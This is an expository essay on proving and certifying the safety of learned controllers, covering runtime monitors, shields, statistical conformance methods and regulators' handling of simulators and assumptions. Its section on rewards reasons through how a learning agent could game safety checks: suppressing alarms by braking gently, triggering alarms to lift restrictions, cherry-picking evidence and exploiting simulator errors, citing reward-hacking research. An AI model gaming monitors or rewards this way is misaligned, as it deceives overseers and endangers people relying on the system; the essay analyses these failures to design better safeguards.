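The monitor may raise no alarm before the train reaches the sign, because each check starts from the latest reading. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a system that passes every check can still drift from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(*n* + 1) in *n* steps. The train reaches the sign after 35 steps, when this bound is 7.2 metres per second and the actual drift is 3.5.

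The remedy is to track, from step to step, the range of possible true values that fits all the readings so far. After three steps, the model predicts a total drop of 0.9. If the sensor shows a drop of 0.6, the difference of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 that two reading errors of 0.1 can explain, so the alarm sounds.

This still assumes the sensor is never off by more than Δ. A wheel that locks suddenly would trigger the alarm, since no train loses 22 metres per second in a tenth of a second. But a wheel that slips gradually could slow by exactly the predicted 0.3 metres per second per step while the train slows by only 0.2.

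Some quantities, such as the actual braking force, have no sensor. For these, the monitor checks whether any value within the assumed range would explain the measurements. If the proof covers braking rates from 2 to 3, a drop of 0.2 within that range correctly raises no alarm, because the controller already allows for it.

### An alarm that comes too late

Timing is a harder problem than noise. While the train coasts, the condition of its brakes doesn't affect its speed, so every check passes. The mismatch only becomes detectable when the train starts braking, 64.9 metres before the sign. With its real brakes, the train needed to start almost 91 metres before the sign, so even a perfect monitor raises the alarm about 26 metres too late.

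Mitsch and Platzer therefore treat the two kinds of alarm differently. A controller monitor detects a bad decision before it reaches the brakes, so a fallback can replace it and the proof still applies. A model monitor detects a physical response only after it has happened. Their recovery theorem for this case holds only if the fallback takes over from the point at which the violation began, which is impossible because that point has already passed.

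The safety guarantee in Mitsch and Platzer's original ModelPlex paper holds after such an alarm only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without that limit, the fallback is a best effort, and the engineer needs a way to discover the mismatch sooner, for example by briefly applying the brakes well before the sign.

### Steering back to states the model covers

Justified speculative control lifts its restrictions after an alarm. Fulton and Platzer tested this in a cruise-control simulator that shifted the relative position of the two cars by 2 units with 5 per cent probability. After 100,000 training steps, 5 of the 12,848 starting states led to a crash, compared with 10,561 for an agent trained without monitors.

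Another tested version changes the agent's objective after an alarm, and the agent then learns to move closer to the states that the model covers. The table shows how many starting states led to a crash.

| Probability of a disturbance | Any action after an alarm | Reward for returning to modelled states |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The second version did better each time, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and Fulton and Platzer call the experiments preliminary. No theorem covers what happens between the alarm and the return.

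The disturbance in this test was also easier to recover from than a lasting fault such as weak brakes. A car that has been knocked closer to its leader still follows the same equations, so it can return to a situation that the proof covers.

### Keeping several proved models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts from a set of models, each with its own safety proof. The program discards a model when a measurement contradicts it. At every step, the agent may take only actions that all the remaining models allow.

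Suppose the set contains three models of the train, with braking rates of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second squared. At 22 metres per second, the most cautious model requires braking from 190 metres before the sign. One step of full braking reduces the speed by 0.2 metres per second, which rules out the models that predict 0.1 and 0.3. Only the correct model remains, so the train may coast again until 96 metres before the sign. Starting with the most cautious model tests the brakes while there is still room to act on the result.

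An active version of the method seeks out such tests by favouring safe actions that tell the models apart. Fulton and Platzer prove three things, on the assumption that one of the initial models is accurate and that some action is always safe under all the remaining ones:

- The agent never reaches an unsafe state.
- The program never discards the accurate model.
- If every state offers a safe action that exposes each wrong model, the active version eventually discards all the wrong ones with probability 1.

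The set was built with programs that change a model and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations and makes the controller more cautious to compensate. Another adapts a proof about a stationary obstacle to an obstacle that moves in a circle.

The experiment tested the method on simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor, fixed for each episode, multiplied the relative acceleration. The method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes and earned more reward than justified speculative control, which crashed 204 times. The set of models available to the method included the correct one, as the theorems require.

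The protection can fail if none of the models is correct. If the train's true braking rate is 1.5, the first measurement contradicts all three models. The published algorithm then allows every action, because "safe under all remaining models" is trivially true when none remain. Models that cover ranges of braking rates would make this less likely, as would a rule that triggers a fallback when no models remain.

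### Tightening the bounds as data arrive

A finite set of models is a coarse way to describe an unknown number. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety once, leaving the unknown quantities as symbols. In one of their train models, the real acceleration is *θu* + *φ*, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and *θ* and *φ* are unknown. The proof needs only bounds on *θ* and *φ*. The shield begins with loose bounds, which force early braking, and becomes more permissive as measurements tighten the bounds.

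Because measurements are noisy, every new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, the total probability of failure that is acceptable, and each update spends part of it. Averaging more measurements gives a tighter bound for the same price. Suppose the train's measured braking averages 2 metres per second squared, single readings have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the update may spend one ten-millionth. The guaranteed braking rate is then:

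| Measurements averaged | Guaranteed braking rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 1.84 |

Under the safety theorem, a run stays safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget if the equations have the right form, the unknown quantities stay within the stated limits, and the noise has the stated distribution and is independent from one measurement to the next. A leaf-covered stretch of track would violate the first assumption if the model treats *θ* as the same everywhere. Feng and colleagues let the unknown slope of a train track vary with position, but the designer has to supply a limit on how fast it changes.

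The experiment compared the adaptive shield with a fixed one and with no shield, using three training runs per setting. The first three columns of numbers show the average return after training.

| Simulated task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Training crashes with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular track, precise sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
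| Train on regular track, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No crashes occurred with either shield, during training or afterwards. These runs are far too short to test a budget of one in ten million per episode, so confidence in that figure has to come from the theorem. The experiment does show that adapting the shield recovers much or all of the performance lost with a fixed, cautious one. The proofs require some expert work, but 27 of the 32 proof obligations needed little or no human help, and an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

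### Measuring the gap with statistics

The methods described so far assume that the equations have the correct form. Statistical methods instead measure how far recorded behaviour departs from a model, whatever the reason.

Conformance testing uses recordings to look for a model that over-approximates the real system. The weakest version, reachset conformance, requires that the model be able to produce, at each moment, every output the real system can produce. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses reachset conformance for safety checks.

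Trace conformance requires the model to be able to reproduce each recording as a whole, while a weaker relation requires only that each recorded value fall within the model's range at that moment. A train whose braking rate fluctuates between 2 and 3 may not match any run of a model that brakes at a constant rate, even though its speed stays within the model's range throughout. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), the weaker relation is enough to transfer safety results from reachability tools, and conformant models of a system's parts can be combined into a conformant model of the whole. But a model that is consistent with every recording from July can still be wrong about the system's behavior in October.

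Conformal prediction, which the F-16 shield used for its error band, bounds the next prediction error with a chosen probability. Given 99 recorded errors, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the next one is no larger than the 95th smallest. The method needs no equations, but the new case must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, and every policy update can change those conditions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines repeated policy updates with a more robust form of the method.

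*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a margin for each state and action, and shows with a stated confidence that the average response stays within it over the whole state space. An engineer could widen a formal model by this margin and prove safety for everything inside. Because the margin limits only the average response, the widened model would need a further allowance for rare bad responses.

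Other work compares simulators with real robots. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) ran the same locomotion algorithm in both settings and measured a clear difference in how well it tracked its target, but did not try to explain the cause. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 88 per cent of 1,000 simulations. The team also runs 50 of those cases on the real robot, which succeeds 14 percentage points less often than the simulator predicted for them. The corrected estimate is 74 per cent, and its confidence interval can be narrower than one based on the 50 real trials alone. If the simulator predicts the real outcomes too poorly, the simulations bring no benefit.

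*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) reports intervals 51.6 per cent narrower on average than those of nine competing methods. But part of that comparison used synthetic simulators, so a team with one ordinary simulator can infer little from the figure about the results it would get.

All three methods evaluate a finished policy by its overall performance. They could show that a reward has produced a policy that fails in reality, but the team would need to run new trials after each training update.

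### The worst plausible model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes bounding the risk of an action across all plausible models of the world. Each candidate model has a probability, which rises or falls with how well the model predicts the data. Before the agent acts, a program calculates the chance of harm under every model that is still plausible, and blocks the action if any of these chances is too high.

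Suppose the train is 100 metres from the sign, and there is a 95 per cent chance that its brakes can slow it at 3 metres per second squared and a 5 per cent chance that they can manage only 2. Coasting for another second leaves 78 metres, which is enough at the higher braking rate but not at the lower one. The risk of passing the sign too fast is 5 per cent when averaged over both models, but 100 per cent under the worst plausible model, so the program blocks the action.

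It is difficult to decide when a model stops being plausible, but probability theory offers an answer if the true model is among the candidates. If the true model's initial probability is *w*, the chance that its probability ever falls below *δw* is at most *δ*. With ten equally likely candidates and *δ* = 0.01, a program that drops a model only when its probability falls below 0.001 has at least a 99 per cent chance of never dropping the true one. Unlike keeping a set of proved models, this approach doesn't discard a model because of one noisy reading.

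However, it also needs the true model to be among the candidates, because it can only pick the worst model from those included. Somebody also has to define harm precisely enough to calculate its probability. A larger set of candidates is more likely to contain the true model, but also more likely to contain a far-fetched one under which every useful action looks dangerous.

### What happens to the reward

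In most of this work, a model failure doesn't change the reward. Feng and colleagues pass on the task reward unchanged. When their shield replaces an action, the training program records the result under the action that the agent proposed, so the agent gets no direct signal that the proposal was unsafe. Among these experiments, only the cruise-control test with a reward for returning to modelled states let a mismatch affect the reward. The discussion below is therefore inference about designs that these experiments didn't test.

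The simplest design withholds the reward whenever the model monitor raises an alarm. This deters the agent only if the reward is normally positive. Qian and Mitsch's task reward consists entirely of penalties, so withholding it would reward the agent for triggering the alarm. Scaling the reward down by some percentage has the same flaw.

Correcting the reward is more promising. Suppose the train coasts at 70 metres from the sign. If the model assumes a braking rate of 3, Qian and Mitsch's monitor allows this and the agent receives its full task reward. Once measurements show the rate is 2, the same formula requires full braking from 96 metres, and coasting at 70 scores −2. A training program that stores past decisions could recalculate their rewards with the corrected rate, and the agent would learn to brake earlier without repeating the mistake. But this method corrects only numbers already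 in the model.

An agent may also learn to avoid triggering the alarm. If the train's brakes are weak, the measurements differ from the model's predictions only when the train brakes, and the difference grows with braking force. A penalty for alarms would therefore train the agent to brake gently or not at all, making the mismatch both harder to detect and more dangerous. Rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model could have the same effect, since a coasting train fits the model perfectly.

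Justified speculative control creates the opposite incentive, because an alarm lifts the restrictions on the agent. An agent that would get more reward by speeding could therefore gain from briefly braking hard on a slippery stretch of rail, if that triggers an alarm and frees it to speed afterwards.

An agent has better incentives when it can gain more freedom to act only by supplying accurate information. In the bridge task, the shield kept the robot out of the river until the robot knew where the bridge was. The robot earned reward for crossing, so it learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Similarly, when there are several proved models, an agent gains more freedom by showing which ones are wrong, while the accurate model continues to restrict it.

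An agent that selects its own evidence can bias the estimate. If the true braking rate is 2 and each reading has a standard deviation of 0.3, an agent that takes 20 readings and keeps only the highest will typically report about 2.6. Feng and colleagues prevent this by hiding the measured values from the part of the agent that decides which measurements to combine, and by letting the program use each measurement in only one control step. Their rule doesn't stop the agent from choosing where to drive. If the model assumes one braking rate for the whole line, an agent that tests its brakes only on dry track can follow the rule and still get a tight bound that fails when the track is covered in wet leaves.

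## Who certifies the model

If an agent can bias the evidence for a model, somebody else has to check the model against the conditions in which it will be used. A proof checker can't do this, so a person or an organisation has to examine the evidence and take responsibility for judging the model good enough. Regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft already make such decisions, though usually about simulators and engineering assumptions rather than formal world models.

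### Four claims behind a proof

A proof that a train stops in time depends on four claims about the real railway, and different people hold the evidence for each.

| Claim | With the braking train | Evidence | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equations have the right form | Speed falls at a steady rate once the brakes go on | Physics and recordings of real stops | Brake engineers who didn't write the model |
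| The parameter values are right | The braking rate is at least 0.8 metres per second squared | Brake tests | An independent test laboratory |
| The conditions hold | The sanders work, and the rails are no more slippery than in the tests | Inspections, maintenance records, weather data | The train operator and the owner of the track |
| Each variable matches its sensor | The "distance to the signal" is measured from the front of the train to the correct signal | Calibration and tests of the complete train | The engineers who install the system, checked by an outside assessor |

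The developer usually knows the most about all four claims, but also gains the most from a model that makes the train look good. A regulator can demand evidence and decide how much risk is acceptable, but it rarely has its own measurements. An AI system can search for gaps in the argument, but it can't work out a braking rate without measurements that people have reason to trust.

The conditions need checking most often. Brake engineers may settle the form of the equations once for a whole class of trains, but a sand hose can block between two inspections. Part of the certifying therefore falls to maintenance staff who may never have seen the proof. The link to the sensors is easy to forget because it isn't part of the theorem. When Qian and Mitsch deliberately connected their train model to the wrong speed limit, the proof remained valid.

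### A simulator in place of animal trials

The best-known case of a regulator accepting a model of a physical system comes from diabetes treatment. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and an artificial pancreas supplies it automatically. A sensor measures glucose, a program calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood glucose.

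Developers used to test insulin-dosing programs on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for the animal trials. Cobelli, one of the simulator's developers, says in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2022) that the substitution saves years.

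The simulator's documentation covers all four kinds of claim to some degree. Its equations describe how glucose moves through the body, and the researchers fitted them to data from 204 healthy people, according to a doctoral thesis by Visentin. The parameter values define 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), chosen to span the variation among real patients. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) covers the link to the hardware, with models of the errors of three glucose sensors and of how two insulin pumps deliver doses. The conditions were narrow, because the FDA accepted the simulator only for certain insulin treatments and only for the stage before human trials.

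Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent among real patients in later trials than among the simulator's virtual patients. The error was dangerous because it made a program that gave too much insulin look safer than it was. The developers found the discrepancy by comparing their simulator with human trials, published it and released an improved version.

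The FDA's approach worked fairly well here. Developers could discard bad programs quickly, and the next stage of testing exposed the simulator's error. If the FDA had let the simulator replace human trials as well, the first evidence of the error might have come from patients using the finished product.

### Rules for simulated driving tests

Car manufacturers also rely on simulation, because many dangerous situations are too rare or too risky to test on the road. UN Regulation 171, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes, covers systems that assist a human driver. An annex recommends how to judge whether a simulator is credible enough to support approval. The manufacturer should:

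- justify the assumptions behind the simulator and explain how they limit its use;
- document the data and the procedure used to set its parameters;
- estimate its numerical errors and look for inputs that make it behave unrealistically;
- justify how far simulated and real results may differ;
- keep every version that produced data for certification.

The annex also calls for a sensitivity analysis, which finds the parameters that affect the result most. For the train travelling at 20 metres per second, lowering the assumed braking rate from 0.8 to 0.7 metres per second squared lengthens the stopping distance from 250 to 286 metres. An error of 5 metres in the train's position changes the result by only 5 metres. An assessor with limited time should therefore look at the brake tests first.

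Regulation 171 also partly addresses the problem of the agent that tests its brakes only on dry track. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, chooses the route, time of day and environmental conditions for the road test, and must include situations close to the system's limits. But if a relevant situation doesn't come up during the drive, the authority relies on evidence from the manufacturer. The annex also advises assessors not to replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's competence with their own.

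On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars, in two versions. Countries that apply the first, UN Regulation 185, will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China supported the second, Global Technical Regulation 26, which falls under an agreement without mutual recognition. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official of the responsible working party gave the date as January 2027.

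Under these rules, manufacturers must show that their virtual tests are credible, submit to audits of their safety management and keep monitoring their cars on the road. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on these processes and a written safety case than on tests with fixed pass marks. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

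The draft set no minimum accuracy for simulators. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, suggests this is because accuracy depends heavily on how each simulator is configured. London works for a company that sells simulators, but the difficulty is real. Some requirements also lack instructions for assessing them, as a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) points out. The working group has started a second phase of drafting, and workshops on applying the rules began in October.

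A simulator can satisfy criteria like these and still be unsuitable for a safety proof. The criteria require close agreement with reality, so an assessor who only compares average predictions with recordings would prefer a simulator that models braking at the typical rate over the cautious model that a proof needs.

### Assumptions about other road users

A driving model also needs assumptions about other road users, which a manufacturer can't get from testing its own car. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the kinds of assumption a safety model should make, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't specify the values.

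The safe gap between cars depends heavily on those numbers. Suppose a car follows another at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), reacts after one second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 105 metres to stop. If the car in front brakes at no more than 6, it takes at least 75 metres to stop, so a gap of 30 metres is enough. If the car in front can brake at 8, it can stop in 56 metres and the gap has to be 49. Both models support a valid proof. Brake tests can show how hard cars can brake, but somebody still has to decide whether to plan for an ordinary car or for the best brakes on the market, and the larger gap leaves room for fewer cars on the road.

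Someone must first decide who counts as a road user. Experts drafting the rules for driverless vehicles considered a proposal to include animals in the definition. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the situations to consider, so the omission mattered less than it would in a formal model, where a theorem about "all road users" would not cover deer if the definition left them out.

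### The assumed pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two air accidents show how an assumption can pass certification and still prove wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if even one sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

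Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), its analysis included four assumptions about pilots:

- They would easily recognise the problem and could counteract it with the normal controls.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls.
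- They would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

Guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, allowed such assumptions. Boeing also tested the failure with pilots in a simulator and rated it "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements had to be.

The simulator test moved the aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't reproduce the sensor failure that could set MCAS off. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the previous flight of the Lion Air aircraft, which had the same fault. Each of the three crews reacted differently, and none reacted as had been assumed. On the earlier flight, the captain switched off the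 electric trim, switched it back on, and then switched it off for the rest of the flight when the problem returned, and the aircraft landed safely.

Boeing's analysis was not a formal proof, but a theorem prover would have accepted the same assumptions. The ACAS X proofs similarly assume that the pilot starts to follow an advisory within a certain time and with a certain minimum acceleration.

The accidents also show why it isn't enough for separate experts to vouch for separate claims. Suppose one expert estimates that the sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, and another that pilots mishandle an MCAS activation once in 1,000 cases. Multiplying the two gives one accident in 100 million flights. But if the sensor failure also sets off confusing alarms, pilots may mishandle one case in ten, which gives one accident in a million flights. Each estimate could be correct for the situation its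 expert examined, so someone also has to examine the two events together.

An accepted assumption can also spread to other designs. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these four assumptions for all its aircraft models. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA have other manufacturers re-examine their assessments too, and develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already called for improvement in 2002.

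### Who checks the developer

Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers write the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. This makes sense because the manufacturer knows the design and has the test data, while an outsider would take longer and might understand the aircraft less well. But cautious assumptions usually cost money, for example by making trains slower, so developers have an incentive to avoid them. With a learned controller they have a further incentive, because an easier model also produces higher rewards in training and a more impressive result to report.

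Dividing the work reduces the conflict of interest. The developer can write the equations while an outside assessor chooses the test conditions and withholds some measurements for a final comparison. The regulator, or a wider public process, can decide how much risk is acceptable.

Independent assessment is harder when several companies build one machine. The British authorities have suggested letting a supplier obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, this would allow an independent audit and avoid repeating it for every car model. But the companies might withhold information from each other, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible. An assessor could also approve the driving system's equations without a car, but not its braking rate, which depends on the car's brakes. The British paper therefore proposes that validation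 still take place in vehicles.

Good assessors may be hard to find, because judging the train model takes knowledge of both railway brakes and dL, and few people are likely to have both. As language models make proofs easier to produce, they will also produce more formal models for these people to read. ARIA's programme therefore includes tools for auditing. Ammann wants AI systems to point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and to direct people to the decisions that most need their attention. Such a tool could turn a formula into a question like "May the train rely on its sanders?", which a brake engineer can answer without knowing logic.

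AI assistance is more trustworthy for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an AI auditor reports that the proof would still hold with the brakes removed, a person can confirm this with the theorem prover, even if the auditor is unreliable. A report that nothing is wrong is only as reliable as the auditor's search. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help people here depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

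### Getting others to accept a proof

A proof is of little use if the regulator won't act on it, even if its author is convinced. Ammann describes this as a problem of moving proofs between organisations. A regulator that receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

Part of certifying the software is simple. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and the regulator can check it against the program installed on the train. Brakes can't be checked this way, because two trains with the same software and type of brake can still differ in wear, load and maintenance. The proof therefore has to come with records about the individual train or with bounds wide enough to cover the whole fleet.

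Companies may also want to keep their designs secret. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the details behind it, but says they need more work before they suit this purpose. Even if they worked perfectly, they should hide only the controller and the steps of the proof. If they also hid the assumed braking rate, the regulator would know that a theorem had been proved but not whether it applied to the train.

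### When the system or its surroundings change

Machine-learning systems change often, so fully approving every update would be slow. A Dutch proposal from October 2026 (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) would have authorities approve how a manufacturer develops, tests and monitors its AI models, so the manufacturer would not need new approval for each update. This is practical, but even a sound process can produce a faulty update.

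Formal methods offer a useful alternative where a proved model exists. With Teuber and colleagues' method, a program can check each retrained network against the existing proof, so the assessors need to return only when the model or the railway changes.

A changed railway is harder to notice, because nobody has to submit an update when leaves fall or traffic grows. Monitoring has to detect these changes. The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, ranking a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. A company could use such measures to decide when to review its assumptions about traffic, without waiting for accidents.

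A new assessment helps only if it covers the right hazards. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve how the aircraft handled near a stall at low speed. Pilots reevaluated the hazards in the simulator, and the rating stayed the same. Neither Boeing's simulator tests nor its written assessment covered the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

### Approved for testing, unfit for training

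Regulation 171 defines validating a simulator as finding out how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Testing a finished controller and training a new one are different uses, so approving a simulator for testing doesn't also approve it for training.

Toffanin (2020) used the diabetes simulator in the first way, to test five versions of an open-source insulin program. The tests varied the patients' sensitivity to insulin by 30 per cent in either direction. Further tests of the most promising versions used mealtime doses that were 50 per cent too large or too small, or 15 minutes early or late. The versions were fixed in advance, so none could adapt to errors in the simulator.

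A reinforcement learning agent can exploit errors in a simulator. Suppose a program has one setting, *d*, from 0 to 10, that determines how aggressively it gives insulin. The harm from high blood sugar is (10 − *d*)². The harm from hypoglycaemia is *d*² in real patients, but only *d*²/4 in the simulator, which underestimates how often hypoglycaemia occurs.

| Setting | Total harm in the simulator | Total harm in real patients |
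|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 52 |
| 5 | 31 | 50 |
| 8 | 20 | 68 |

If doctors propose settings 4 and 5, the simulator ranks them correctly and is off by less than 20 points, so it might well be accepted as a test for cautious programs. An agent that searches all the settings chooses 8, which is the best in the simulator but the worst of the three for patients. At that setting, the simulator is off by 48 points.

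Testing the agent on virtual patients it didn't train on would not reveal this, because they share the same equations. The reward can also be wrong even when the simulator is right. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used a version of the diabetes simulator as one of four environments for studying reward hacking. It treated each simulator as correct and made the reward slightly wrong. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the intended one.

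Approving a model for training would therefore require evidence about every controller that training might produce, not just a few sensible ones. An assessor could test the model by optimising controllers against it, as with learned robot simulators, and compare the results with measurements where this is safe. In the insulin example, the assessor could also require the model to assume at least as much hypoglycaemia as real patients experience. With *d*² in place of *d*²/4, the agent chooses 5, which is also best for patients.

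The final test should then use something other than the training model, because training selected the controller for its score on that model. For an artificial pancreas, this would leave even more faults to find in human trials than there were in the years after 2008.
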